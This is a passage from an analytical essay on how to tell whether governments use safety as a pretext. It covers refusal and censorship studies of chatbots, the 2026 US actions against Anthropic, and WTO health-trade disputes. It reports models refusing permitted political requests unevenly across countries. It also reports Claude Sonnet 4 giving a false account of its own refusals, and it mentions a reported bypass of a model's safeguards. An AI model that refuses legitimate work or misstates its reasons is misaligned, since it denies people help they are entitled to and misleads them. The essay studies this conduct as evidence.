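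They then reduced each prompt to its topic and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about that topic. Their *rate of refusal* is the share of complete refusals among usable answers to the original prompts. Their *rate of censorship* is the same share for the topic-only versions.

| Model | Rate of refusal | Rate of censorship |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
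| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most of the models practise some form of censorship, counting any rate above zero. They single out DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1. The Llama rate is very unreliable because 87% of that model's answers to the topic-only prompts were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the rate covers only the remaining 13%.

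The definition of censorship is open to a more basic challenge, because nothing in the test connects a refusal to a government. A model might decline to discuss a topic because it is clumsy or has little information. Rewriting the prompt also removes the harmful request along with most of the political content. Suppose a prompt asks for a post urging attacks on a minority, and the topic-only version asks whether the model can answer questions about ethnic tension. A good safety rule would make a model refuse the first and accept the second.

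The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as evidence of censorship. Its introduction looks for a drop in refusals once the political intent is removed, but its measure counts the refusals that remain. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 32.5% to 0.9%, so it appears to be the most censored of the seven models by the first standard and the least censored by the second.

A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of politics. Yadav and colleagues edited two small models' internal representations of the prompts to remove the concept of politics but keep the rest of the meaning. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo's from 21% to 9%. This suggests that Llama was refusing prompts because they were political, but it doesn't show that any particular government benefited.

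They also concluded that refusals didn't differ across countries, although the models refused prompts about China and Russia most often and prompts about the United States and France least often. Their conclusion is weak evidence against Liu and colleagues' result, because the rewritten prompts differed in more than the country's name. The newest of the seven models also dates from January 2025, so the results are of little use for judging the systems people use now.

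### Innocent explanations

Some refusals do come from general caution. Liu and colleagues also tested requests for help with acts such as rigging elections and staging coups, which any safety rule should block. GPT-5.5 refused 90% of them and DeepSeek 79%. Compared with equally harmful non-political requests, the Chinese models seemed to refuse political ones more than the American models did, by 18 points. But that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and it vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. General caution can't explain why Kimi helped with a petition in Canada but refused the same petition in China.

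Training data could explain that, since models can absorb a government's preferences from text the government has shaped. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, tested this by further training Llama 2, an American model, on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, the retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original almost 80% of the time. If training data is the explanation, the developer was not acting on orders, but the government is still responsible for its influence on the model.

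Training data doesn't make favouritism unavoidable, though. In the Oversight Board's test, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers or poems, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally for both groups of countries. Other American models were as uneven as the Chinese ones:

| Model | Refused, places that punish criticism | Refused, places that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% |
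| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |

The American models' refusals did not protect their own government. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. Its explanation for such refusals was sometimes that it didn't make protest material about any political leader, which was untrue, since it made the Trump flyers. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable, and changing the leader named in a request can expose a false explanation.

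Local law and the user's safety are a more sympathetic explanation for refusals, but they don't account for all of them. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. When models advised against protesting in the more repressive countries, 57% of their answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the freer ones. A flyer can land someone in prison in Saudi Arabia, but the Board sent its requests from Australia, where making the flyer is legal, and a model could warn the user and still help. Danger to the user also doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, a democracy, and only 7.5% of those about the other four free countries.

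Liu and colleagues can't rule out this explanation, because their foreign places were all in democracies. A model that refused in order to protect users in any repressive country would show the same gap as one that refused in order to protect Beijing. Adding Vietnam or Saudi Arabia would help to distinguish the two. The Board's opinion questions, which asked whether leaders were doing a good job and deserved support or protest, come close to making this comparison. DeepSeek-V3 sided with the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about them, but with the Saudi authorities in only 46% and the Thai authorities in 47%. That looks like favouritism towards the government of the country where DeepSeek was developed, and concern for users' safety doesn't easily explain it.

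The evidence is less clear on whether models from other countries favour their own governments. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* reports very high refusal rates in Russian for two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT. But YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which doesn't obviously serve the Russian government. Favouritism can also appear when a model does answer. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in otherwise identical legal scenarios about war and checks whether a model calls an act a crime when one country commits it but only a potential crime when the other does.

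### Tracing the pattern to a rule

Liu and colleagues say they can't show that Chinese regulation caused the gap. Models from different countries also differ in their training data, design and developers' choices, and the experiment doesn't identify when in development the pattern arose.

Pan and Xu found a hint that China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, may have increased refusals. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the rules took effect and refused much less than the later Chinese models. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, which could explain the difference. A better test would run the same swap on versions of one model from just before and just after a rule took effect, or on a company's domestic and export versions of a model.

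Even then, a swap would show whom the rule protected but not officials' reasons for it. In China the political aim is written into the rules, so the gap doesn't expose a pretext. A swap would be more useful where a government insists that its rule is only about safety. Suppose that after its accuracy review, Finch, the invented chatbot, refused questions about the minister's road contracts but still answered the same questions about an opposition mayor's. The wish to keep voters from being told the wrong polling day would not explain the difference.

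## Two United States actions against one AI developer

In 2026 the United States government twice restricted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, citing national security both times. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreigners from using two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same administration took both actions within four months, so it is fair to ask the same questions about each. They can be answered much more fully for the Pentagon's action, because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its records.

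### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself picks a target and fires. Officials didn't treat these limits as a danger at first. Judge Rita Lin records in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

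That autumn the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

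In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, so the demand wasn't aimed at Anthropic in particular. A buyer can refuse a product that comes with conditions, and an army has better reasons than most buyers to do so. The suspicion of pretext comes from what the government did next.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he will designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits |
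| 26 February | Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| 27 February | At 3:47 p.m. President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; about an hour later Hegseth announces the designation and bans military contractors from any business with the company |
| 2 March | Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, writes a memo justifying the designation |
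| 3 March | Hegseth formally makes the designation, under two statutes |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei that the two sides are "very close" |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, one case for each statute |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the actions before her |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the designation under the other statute |

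### The facts behind Lin's ruling

Congress created this kind of designation for suppliers who might sabotage sensitive military systems. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought someone had crossed its limits. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the official reasons appeared pretextual. She relied on facts similar to those that the Supreme Court listed as possible signs of a hidden purpose in *Arlington Heights*, a 1977 case about alleged racial discrimination in zoning. They include what officials said and whether they departed from normal procedure.

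Lin began with what officials had said. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". These insults are fairly weak evidence of pretext, since officials may be rude about a company they sincerely fear, and both men also complained that a supplier was trying to control military decisions. Lin distinguished a recent case in which the government had a real security reason for an order and the hostile remarks appeared only in accompanying talking points. Michael's memo is stronger evidence because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen, although talking to reporters doesn't make a model easier to sabotage.

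Officials also skipped required steps. The statute in Lin's case required Hegseth to determine that no milder measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted that none was available, but nothing in the record shows that he considered any. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company he was assessing. He said that reorganisations had given his office the job, but nobody had changed the rule. Haste could explain some of this, but not why Hegseth announced his conclusion before Michael wrote the analysis.

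The evidence was weak. Michael finished his four pages one business day after the announcement and didn't explain how Anthropic could access a model running on the department's systems. Anthropic's officers testified that it couldn't, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The officers weren't neutral, but the government offered nothing to contradict them. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were saying that live access was not the department's "true concern".

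An official who had honestly misunderstood the technology would also drop a mistaken claim. But one might expect that official to reconsider the decision too, and MLex reports that the department refused Anthropic's request to do so.

The government had an obvious milder option. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes Lin as saying in March that "the Department of War could just stop using Claude". The government later replied that this wouldn't have dealt with subcontractors who used Claude. Lin answered that Michael hadn't raised that problem in his memo and that ordinary contracting rules already seemed to cover it.

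The actions also went far beyond military systems. Trump's order took Claude away from the federal housing finance regulator, which concerns about sabotage in a weapons system did not require. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Finally, officials kept acting as though they trusted the company. On 4 March, two days after describing it as an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin said that her finding of pretext didn't depend on this email. The email is good evidence against the reason the government's lawyers relied on in California, which was the fear that a hostile company would secretly tamper with its model. No new contract could remove that danger, which the lawyers said existed regardless of the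 department's contractual rights. The email is almost no evidence against a worry about the contract's limits, because a new contract would have removed that danger, and an official who was sincerely worried about it would have kept negotiating.

Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude creates a similar problem. A government can need a product from a company it distrusts, but if it expected hidden sabotage, it would hardly force that company to keep supplying the product. In April, White House officials were also discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered a saboteur.

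### The government's defence

The government said it had objected to Anthropic's contract position, not its speech. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the penalties came only after it refused the new contract term. Officials had also kept negotiating after the company's public statements, which would be odd if they were punishing it for those statements. The lawyers said officials would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without commenting publicly.

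Lin replied that the law required proof that officials *would* have acted without the speech, not just that they *could* have. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and nobody had called the company a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She thought the government was punishing Anthropic in public while trying to make a deal with it in private.

The timing of the penalties doesn't show whether the company's refusal or its criticism of the government angered officials, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both and the penalties came the next day. Comparing the company with a developer that had turned down the same term without saying so publicly would help. There may be no such developer, since Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

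Both sides argued about speech, but the designation may also have been a way to pressure Anthropic into signing the contract. On 24 February Hegseth offered to withhold it if Anthropic signed, which suggests that he was using it as leverage. A security label used to win a contract dispute would still be a pretext, because its purpose would be to make a company obey, but it wouldn't necessarily be retaliation for speech. A court could therefore reject the retaliation claim and leave the question of pretext partly open.

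### The appeals court's different answer

The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, three appeals judges refused to suspend the designation under that law while they considered it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the Pentagon's technology chief insisted the ban stood despite Lin's injunction. Her order didn't cover the 2018 law, which helps explain the claim.

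In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a majority of two that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude. He noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

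Lin found little to worry about in such incidents. The refusals she discussed were at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation came from one unnamed executive's question to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. An army might reasonably remain nervous after hearing this, but it is harder to see why it would suspect sabotage.

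The majority didn't need to suspect sabotage, because the two statutes use different words. The statute in Lin's case covers an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" one. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the law required no bad intent, since the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that openly builds limits into its product can be a supply chain risk.

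Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind nefarious actors who work by deception. Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower danger. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that suppliers could now face exclusion for enforcing ordinary licence terms.

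The majority has a better argument about future models. Katsas pointed out at the hearing that the military will soon need a new version of its current model, so tests of today's Claude offer limited assurance about later ones. At a hearing before Lin in July, the government's lawyers said that a model is so "enormous and opaque" that the department can't inspect it like hardware, according to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. This is true of every developer's models. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to treat it differently.

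A broad definition of risk makes a pretext harder to detect. An official who wants to punish a company can point to a limit its product really has, much as a Singaporean minister can point to a statement that really is false. Judges may then have no reason to ask why the official picked that company.

The rulings conflict less on motive than their outcomes suggest. Katsas wrote that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin focused mainly on different speech, the company's public criticism of the department's demands. She also considered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. A contract dispute could explain an exclusion from the department's own supply chain much more easily than it could explain those bans. Still, Katsas's court rejected a retaliation claim over the same dispute, so it is wrong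 to say simply that the courts found the designation retaliatory.

For now Anthropic has won under one statute and lost under the other. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the judges will probably agree, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases are encouraging for Anthropic, but they would be stronger evidence with a count of the requests that the court turned down.

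### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company, the department told it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, including Americans.

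The government didn't publish the order, so most of what is known about it comes from the company it restricted. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, according to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and no worse than those in other models already on sale. It objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The *Wall Street Journal* traced the letter to a warning that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the White House.

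The government lifted the restriction in stages, and both models were available again by 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Some commentators thought the government was improvising. According to Just Security's essay, the administration had discarded its predecessor's tools for finding dangerous capabilities, including a scheme for collecting developers' safety test results, and then had to react to a powerful model without them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, called the order "baffling" because officials had been loosening controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off allies who used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had said that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American national security staff depend, yet the order made Anthropic do much the same to friendly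 governments.

Others suspected that the order was punishment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, given the Pentagon's designation and the lack of any explanation for singling out its models. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called the order a significant step in politicising AI, though he also blamed Anthropic for inviting sweeping controls. The letter arrived two days after Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of powerful models. That timing is poor evidence of a grudge, because an official might have used the essay as an excuse, but one who shared Amodei's fears might also have acted that week.

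Officials may have been genuinely alarmed. Anthropic itself had presented Mythos as the leading example of a model that could threaten national security, and a way around the safeguards on the company's newest models would worry any competent official, even if it later proved minor. Jassy's reported role also makes it less likely that the alarm was invented, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from a false alarm about its products. These explanations can also be true together, since officials who are frightened and have no plan will improvise.

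### Applying Lin's list to both actions

| Fact | Pentagon designation | Commerce order |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' words | Insults, and press criticism cited as a risk | No insults in the order as Anthropic described it |
| Procedure | Required steps skipped | Unknown; Commerce often sends private letters |
| Evidence | Four-page memo with no technical basis | A specific reported weakness, but no published proof |
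| Milder option | Stop buying Claude | Possibly a deadline for fixing the weakness |
| Conduct at odds with the stated fear | "Very close" email and talks about Mythos | Looser controls on chips for China |
| Reach | Every agency and military contractor | Every foreign national, including allies and staff |
| What happened later | Government defended it in court | Government lifted it within three weeks |

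Like the designation, the Commerce order is extraordinarily broad and targets one company, but its breadth is weaker evidence of pretext. Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic did nothing to protect a military system, whereas a general suspension does keep foreign adversaries from exploiting a flaw, even though it also cuts off everyone else. An official with only hours to act might choose a suspension for that reason. Giving Anthropic a few days to repair the flaw would have been less restrictive, but whether that was safe depends on how serious the flaw was.

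Commerce's secrecy should count for little as evidence of a pretext. Just Security's legal analysis suggests that Commerce probably used its power to inform a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department uses that power fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and doesn't publish the letters. Applying it to every foreigner in the world was new.

The quick reversal is evidence against a plan to cripple the company, as it was when Malaysia unblocked Grok. The action could still have been a short warning, or pressure that officials dropped when Anthropic gave them something they wanted.

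The talks about Mythos undermine the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was a likely saboteur, but they make real alarm in June more believable, because they show that officials took Mythos's abilities seriously. They also show that parts of the government were on good terms with the company by then.

Commerce was among the agencies that Lin found had violated the First Amendment, because its offices removed Anthropic's products in March. They did so under Trump's order, so this is weak evidence of the department's own motives in June. The president's attitude is more relevant, and conclusions about it from one case affect how people judge the other. Suppose the known facts about the Commerce order are twice as likely if it was a pretext as if it was not. Someone who begins with odds of 1 to 9 that it was a pretext would end at 2 to 9, or 18%. Someone persuaded by Lin that this administration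 punishes Anthropic might begin at even odds and would end at 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show how people who agree on the known facts about the June order can still disagree about whether it was a pretext, because they drew different conclusions from the March case.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

The government's treatment of OpenAI is the best available check on whether officials singled out Anthropic. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February ban, so officials had no obvious grudge against it. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. This makes it less likely that the government invented its concern about powerful models to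 hurt Anthropic.

The treatment was still unequal, because agreeing to a slower launch is a much smaller burden than withdrawing a product that customers already depend on. One innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was already in use, while the government could still ask OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back. The comparison is also less useful if the request came after critics had accused officials of singling out Anthropic, since the officials would then have had a reason to look even-handed.

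For a better check, government testers could have tried the reported bypass on every comparable model on sale on 12 June. If it worked equally well on several models and only Anthropic received a letter, that would be selective enforcement. If it worked only on Fable 5, the government had a good reason to treat Anthropic differently.

The Lawfare article describes these arrangements as a licensing system in practice, though they are not one in law. An executive order of 2 June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. No statute obliges a developer to obtain approval, and a company that objects can refuse and go to court. But a developer that has watched a rival lose its two best products overnight may not feel free to refuse a request. Whether the arrangements count as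 licensing depends on whether the test is legal duty or companies' willingness to refuse.

The secrecy of the criteria matters more for detecting pretexts. Under the kind of licensing law that Mark and Scher propose, a rejected developer could compare its treatment with a published standard and with the models that regulators had approved, but an informal request provides neither. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a weakness helps people exploit it, but officials could publish what they require of a model without describing how to defeat its safeguards.

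### Documents that would settle the motive

Just Security's legal analysis says Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models are likely to have it too. An explanation written now would help, but records from June would be harder to tailor. The most useful would be:

- The letter itself. If Commerce relied on the power that Just Security describes, it should have connected the models to weapons of mass destruction. A missing connection would suggest that officials had grabbed the nearest available law.
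- The technical report on the bypass, with its date and any tests on rival models. A careful report finished before 12 June would support the stated reason. One finished afterwards would look like Michael's memo.
- Messages between the White House, Commerce and Amazon in the days before the order. Discussion of the weakness would fit real alarm, while discussion of Amodei's essay or Anthropic's lawsuits would suggest punishment.
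- The record of each stage of the lifting. If Anthropic repaired something before each one, officials were probably acting on the danger they had described. If it conceded something unrelated, such as the disputed Pentagon terms, they were probably using the order as leverage.

Investigators could obtain these papers without making the bypass public, because a judge or a congressional committee can read sensitive technical details in private. Michael's memo and his email to Amodei became public because Anthropic sued the Pentagon. By July, Anthropic had its models back and much less reason to sue over the Commerce order.

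## Whether evidence requirements detect pretext

Under an *evidence requirement*, a government can impose or keep a restriction only if it states its evidence of the harm and lets someone review that evidence. The Pentagon would have struggled to meet this requirement in its dispute with Anthropic, because its memo never explained how the company could reach a model running on the department's own systems. But honest governments can fail the requirement too, and the more often they do, the less useful it is as a test for pretext.

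The weakest evidence requirement is that officials name the harm. A stricter one requires them to publish an assessment of how likely and how serious the harm is, let outside experts examine it, and show that the restriction would reduce the harm. This last requirement matters most when officials use a real danger to justify an unrelated rule. A legislature that demanded evidence for each clause of the hypothetical chatbot bill would have noticed that errors about polling days didn't support the clause the ally added.

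An evidence requirement should also be harder for a government to meet when its safety reason is a pretext. A sincere government has usually studied the harm before deciding to act, so it only has to publish what it knows. A government with a hidden aim has to produce a study of a danger it hasn't investigated, find experts willing to sign it, and risk someone checking it.

This advantage shrinks when sincere governments also lack evidence to publish. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of pretextual restrictions fail the requirement and 20% of sincere ones do, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the harm is so new that 60% of sincere restrictions fail, the ratio falls to 1.3. The requirement still stops as many pretexts, but failing it is only weak evidence of pretext. Trade law offers some real experience with such requirements.

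### Health rules and disguised protectionism

A government that bans foreign fish or beef on health grounds may fear disease or may want to protect its own producers from competition. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has been trying to tell these motives apart since 1995. In its introduction to the subject, reprinted by the Jean Monnet Program (2025), the WTO warns that an unnecessary health restriction can be "a very effective protectionist device" and that its technical complexity makes it hard to challenge.

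The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994) lets governments protect human, animal and plant health under several conditions. These bear most directly on evidence:

- **Risk assessment.** A government must base its measure on an assessment of the risk and may not keep the measure without sufficient scientific evidence.
- **Consistency.** It may not demand much more protection against one risk than against a comparable one if the difference is arbitrary and results in discrimination or "a disguised restriction on international trade".
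- **Provisional measures.** When the science is insufficient, it may act on the information available, but it must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time.

A government must also explain its reasons if an affected exporting country asks. In a technical dispute, the panel hearing the case should consult experts of its own choosing. The panel can check whether ministers acted as if they believed in the danger, without having to work out what they were thinking.

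### The Australian salmon ban

In 1975 Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon, citing the risk of disease. After Canada asked for access to the market, Australian officials studied the risk from wild Pacific salmon caught at sea. Their 1995 draft report recommended allowing imports under certain conditions, but their final report in December 1996 recommended keeping the ban, and the director of quarantine kept it. Canada took the case to the WTO and won before a panel in June 1998.

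Australia appealed, and the WTO's *Australia* (1998) gives the decision of the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels. It began with the risk assessment, which had to do three things:

1. identify the diseases and the biological and economic damage they might do;
2. evaluate how likely the diseases were to enter and spread, and how likely the damage was;
3. evaluate how that likelihood would change under each measure Australia might adopt.

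The final report covered 24 diseases, but in places it described harm only as possible. The Appellate Body held that Australia had to evaluate how probable the harm was. The report also listed five ways of handling imports, from heat treatment to gutting, but did not properly compare how far each would reduce the overall risk. Australia therefore had no valid risk assessment.

An honest government could meet this standard more easily than it might seem. It may express the likelihood in words, rely on another country's assessment, act on a small risk, or even decide to accept no risk at all. But it can't skip the assessment just because much is unknown.

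The Appellate Body then compared salmon with other fish. Australia admitted frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, although the evidence suggested that they were at least as risky as salmon. Australia objected to the comparison, but the Appellate Body held that two imports are comparable if they share a risk of even one disease.

Officials can be inconsistent through carelessness, so Canada also had to show that the difference amounted to a disguised restriction on trade. The panel had relied on three "warning signals" and three additional factors, which the Appellate Body reviewed one by one.

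| Fact about the ban | Appellate Body's view |
|---|---|
| Australia had no good reason for treating salmon more strictly | A warning signal |
| The gap was large: a total ban against free entry | A separate warning signal |
| Australia had no proper risk assessment | A "strong indication" that health was not the real concern |
| The rules discriminated between salmon and the other fish | Struck out, because it repeated the first signal |
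| Officials reversed the draft report's advice without explanation | Relevant, but not proof by itself |
| Australia might not control salmon as strictly within its borders | Relevant, but with little weight |

The five remaining facts together were enough. By striking out the sixth, the Appellate Body avoided counting the same evidence twice. Critics make that mistake when they treat vague wording and wide discretion as independent signs of pretext. The Appellate Body may still have counted some evidence twice. Australia argued that the size of the gap also repeated the first signal, and the two do overlap, since both come from comparing the salmon ban with the lenient rules for herring and ornamental fish.

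The reversal between the two reports comes closest to evidence of motive. The panel suspected that the government had given in to pressure to protect the domestic salmon industry. Officials also change drafts when reviewers find mistakes, but then they can normally say what the mistakes were.

Australia's poor report helped it on one point. Canada had also argued that a milder measure would have given Australia all the protection it wanted. The Appellate Body couldn't decide this, partly because Australian officials had never assessed how well the milder options worked. This gives a government some reason not to study a milder measure if it suspects that the measure would be enough.

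Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued new import guidelines. Canada challenged those too (Taylor, 2000, *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*).

### What winning or losing proves

In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The ban failed the risk assessment test because the European studies didn't look specifically at residues in the meat of treated cattle. But the Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding of disguised protectionism, partly because Europeans had shown genuine anxieties about the hormones. In the Appellate Body's view, then, a critic who took the missing assessment as sufficient proof of a pretext would have been wrong.

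Governments defending health measures at the WTO have lost at least part of nearly every case that reached a ruling. In a recent example, a panel found that Costa Rica had broken the risk assessment rule in a dispute with Mexico over avocados. These losses are weak evidence of how many health measures are pretexts, because defendants usually lose at least part of other trade disputes too. *U.S. "Wins" and "Losses" in WTO Disputes* (2020) counted 84 cases against the United States that ended in an adopted ruling, and 72 of them (86%) included at least one violation. By that count, the United States did slightly better than the average defendant. Defendants lose so often partly because governments tend to bring the cases they expect to win, and because a procedural lapse can count as a violation.

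Winning a trade dispute doesn't prove that a government's safety reasons were sincere. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, South Korea banned 28 fishery products from eight Japanese prefectures. Japan challenged the ban without arguing that Korea lacked scientific evidence, and won before a WTO panel. The Appellate Body reversed most of that ruling in 2019. Brewster and Fischer (2021), in *Fishy SPS Measures?*, point out that the Appellate Body never found the Korean measures lawful. It found that the panel had considered only part of the level of protection Korea had chosen, and it had no power to gather the missing facts itself.

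The rule on provisional measures may be the most useful for new dangers, because it tests what a government does after it acts. Prevost (2005) describes its conditions as "rigorous, yet realistic" protection against protectionism. In December 2024, a WTO panel found that Panama had not met them. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Panama Restrictions on Costa Rican Ag Violates WTO Rules Dispute Panel Says* (2024), the panel held that a ban on Costa Rican strawberries couldn't be provisional because Panama already had enough information to assess the risk from a pesticide. The panel also came close to finding pretext directly when it concluded that a suspension of banana and plantain imports was not meant to protect against a banana disease. Panama appealed the ruling.

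The European Union investigated the risks of six hormones in meat. TheCattleSite's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* reports that the EU's scientists found substantial evidence that one of them causes cancer, and the EU banned that one permanently. The scientists couldn't determine the risk from the other five, which the EU restricted provisionally. A protectionist government would have had less reason to investigate, since it might have learned that the danger was small. But it could also have picked scientists who were sure to find a danger, so an investigation is better evidence of a genuine safety concern if outsiders can check the work.

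### Acting before the evidence exists

AI regulators have two problems that the salmon inspectors mostly didn't have. The harm may never have happened before, and the developer holds much of the evidence, including the model itself, its test results and its records of misuse. A regulator may need the legal power to inspect a model before it can show that the model is dangerous, and an evidence requirement could deny the regulator that power.

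In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accepted that evidence is indispensable but warned that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks. They compared calls for "evidence-based AI policy" with debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries demanded more proof to delay regulation. They wanted the earliest AI rules to help people find and study the risks, and listed 15 goals for such rules.

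That July, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, that evidence should inform AI policy. They wanted governments to use policy to generate evidence rather than wait for it, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring more transparency from developers and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

Both papers call for rules that produce evidence, so they agree more than their titles suggest. The harder disagreement is over what a government may do before it has that evidence. People who mainly fear a catastrophe will want it to be able to block a model on reasonable suspicion, while those who mainly fear a pretext will object that a dishonest official can always claim to have a suspicion. Rules that only require disclosure partly avoid this choice, because it is hard to silence a critic by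 requiring test results to be published, though officials could still use such rules to overload a company with paperwork.

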